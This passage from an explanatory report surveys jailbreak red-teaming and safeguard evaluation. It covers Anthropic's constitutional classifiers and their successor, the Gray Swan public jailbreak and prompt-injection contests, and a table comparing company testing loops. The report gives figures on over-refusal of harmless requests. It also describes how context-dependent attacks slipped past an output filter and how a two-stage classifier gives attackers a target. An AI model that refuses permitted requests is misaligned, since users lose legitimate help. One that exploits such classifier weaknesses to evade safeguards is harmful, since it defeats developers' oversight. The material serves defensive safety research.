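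Anthropic then revised the filters to make them more practical. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that 4.4% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against the revised filters in an automated evaluation. Without filters, the rate was 86%, according to Blockchain News' *Anthropic Reports Classifiers Cut Claude Jailbreak Rate from 86% to 4.4%*, which summarises a post by the company. The revised filters refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests and increased compute use by 23.7%. The extra refusals amount to about 19 of the 5,000 conversations tested, too few to be statistically significant.

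These refusal and cost figures are for the revised version, but the 183 testers attacked the prototype, so their 3,000 hours of testing can't establish how hard the revised version is to break. Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that participants in a bug bounty, in which the company invited people to break the system, found one universal jailbreak.

For the next version, Anthropic's researchers attacked the existing filters again and found two classes of attack that got through. The old output filter judged each response without the earlier conversation, so it could miss responses that were harmful only in context. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a classifier that reads the whole exchange, a change that addresses a general weakness instead of particular prompts.

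Running a large classifier on every exchange would take a lot of computation, so the new system works in two stages. Lightweight classifiers check all the traffic and pass only suspicious exchanges to a classifier that needs more computation. The system also uses linear probes, which are very small classifiers that run on activity the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues report that the system uses 40 times less computation than their exchange classifier alone, and Anthropic estimates that it adds about 1% to the computation needed. The two-stage design gives attackers another target, because an exchange that the first stage classifies as harmless never reaches the second.

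The new system refuses 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of human testing, nobody found an attack that made it answer all eight target questions in as much detail as an unprotected model would. The testers could invent new attacks, but the test covered only eight questions, and a jailbreak that worked on most of them would again not have counted as a success.

Anthropic used HackerOne, a company that organises security testing, to support the human testers. Cunningham and colleagues also thank the UK AI Security Institute, CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI for attacking various versions of the system, but the acknowledgement does not include their findings.

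### Public contests

Public contests let people outside the companies attack different developers' models under the same rules. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) describes one of the largest. Gray Swan, which also tests models privately for all three companies, opened its first contest in September 2024. According to its chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, contestants jailbroke models from every participating company. They jailbroke some open Chinese models within minutes, while models from OpenAI and Anthropic took many hours, though usually no more than about a day.

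Fredrikson thinks the models have since become much more robust. Attacks on agents also need more technical skill than attacks on chatbots, so fewer people are now able and willing to attempt them. If a contest finds fewer successful attacks than an earlier one, better defences may be only part of the reason.

On 20 October 2026, Gray Swan launched a prompt injection contest with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios each week until 2 November. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and the AI developer Reflection AI sponsor it. Kahn wrote at the launch, before there were any results. The contest should complement the companies' own tests, because contestants attack models with their safeguards in place. OpenAI ran its GPT-Red tests without system-level protections, and Google DeepMind tested the Gemini 2.5 model mostly in isolation. The contest is only partly independent, because companies whose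 models Gray Swan tests help pay for the prizes.

| Loop | Who built the attack | What the company trained or revised | What it held out | Who measured the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 | Google DeepMind, with three automated searches | The model | Some tools, conversations and private details, but not the search methods | Google DeepMind |
| OpenAI, GPT-Red | OpenAI, with a trained attacker | The model, GPT-5.6 | The stronger half of the attacks, one dataset per area and all agentic coding, but not the attacker | OpenAI |
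| OpenAI, universal jailbreaks | OpenAI's automated search, four private firms and the UK AI Security Institute | Mainly the safeguards around GPT-5.6 | Outside testers' attacks, until they reported them | OpenAI and the outside testers, with OpenAI publishing the results |
| Anthropic, Constitutional Classifiers and successor | Anthropic's researchers and paid outside testers | The filters around Claude | New attacks that outside testers devised | Anthropic, with further testing by two government institutes and FAR.AI |
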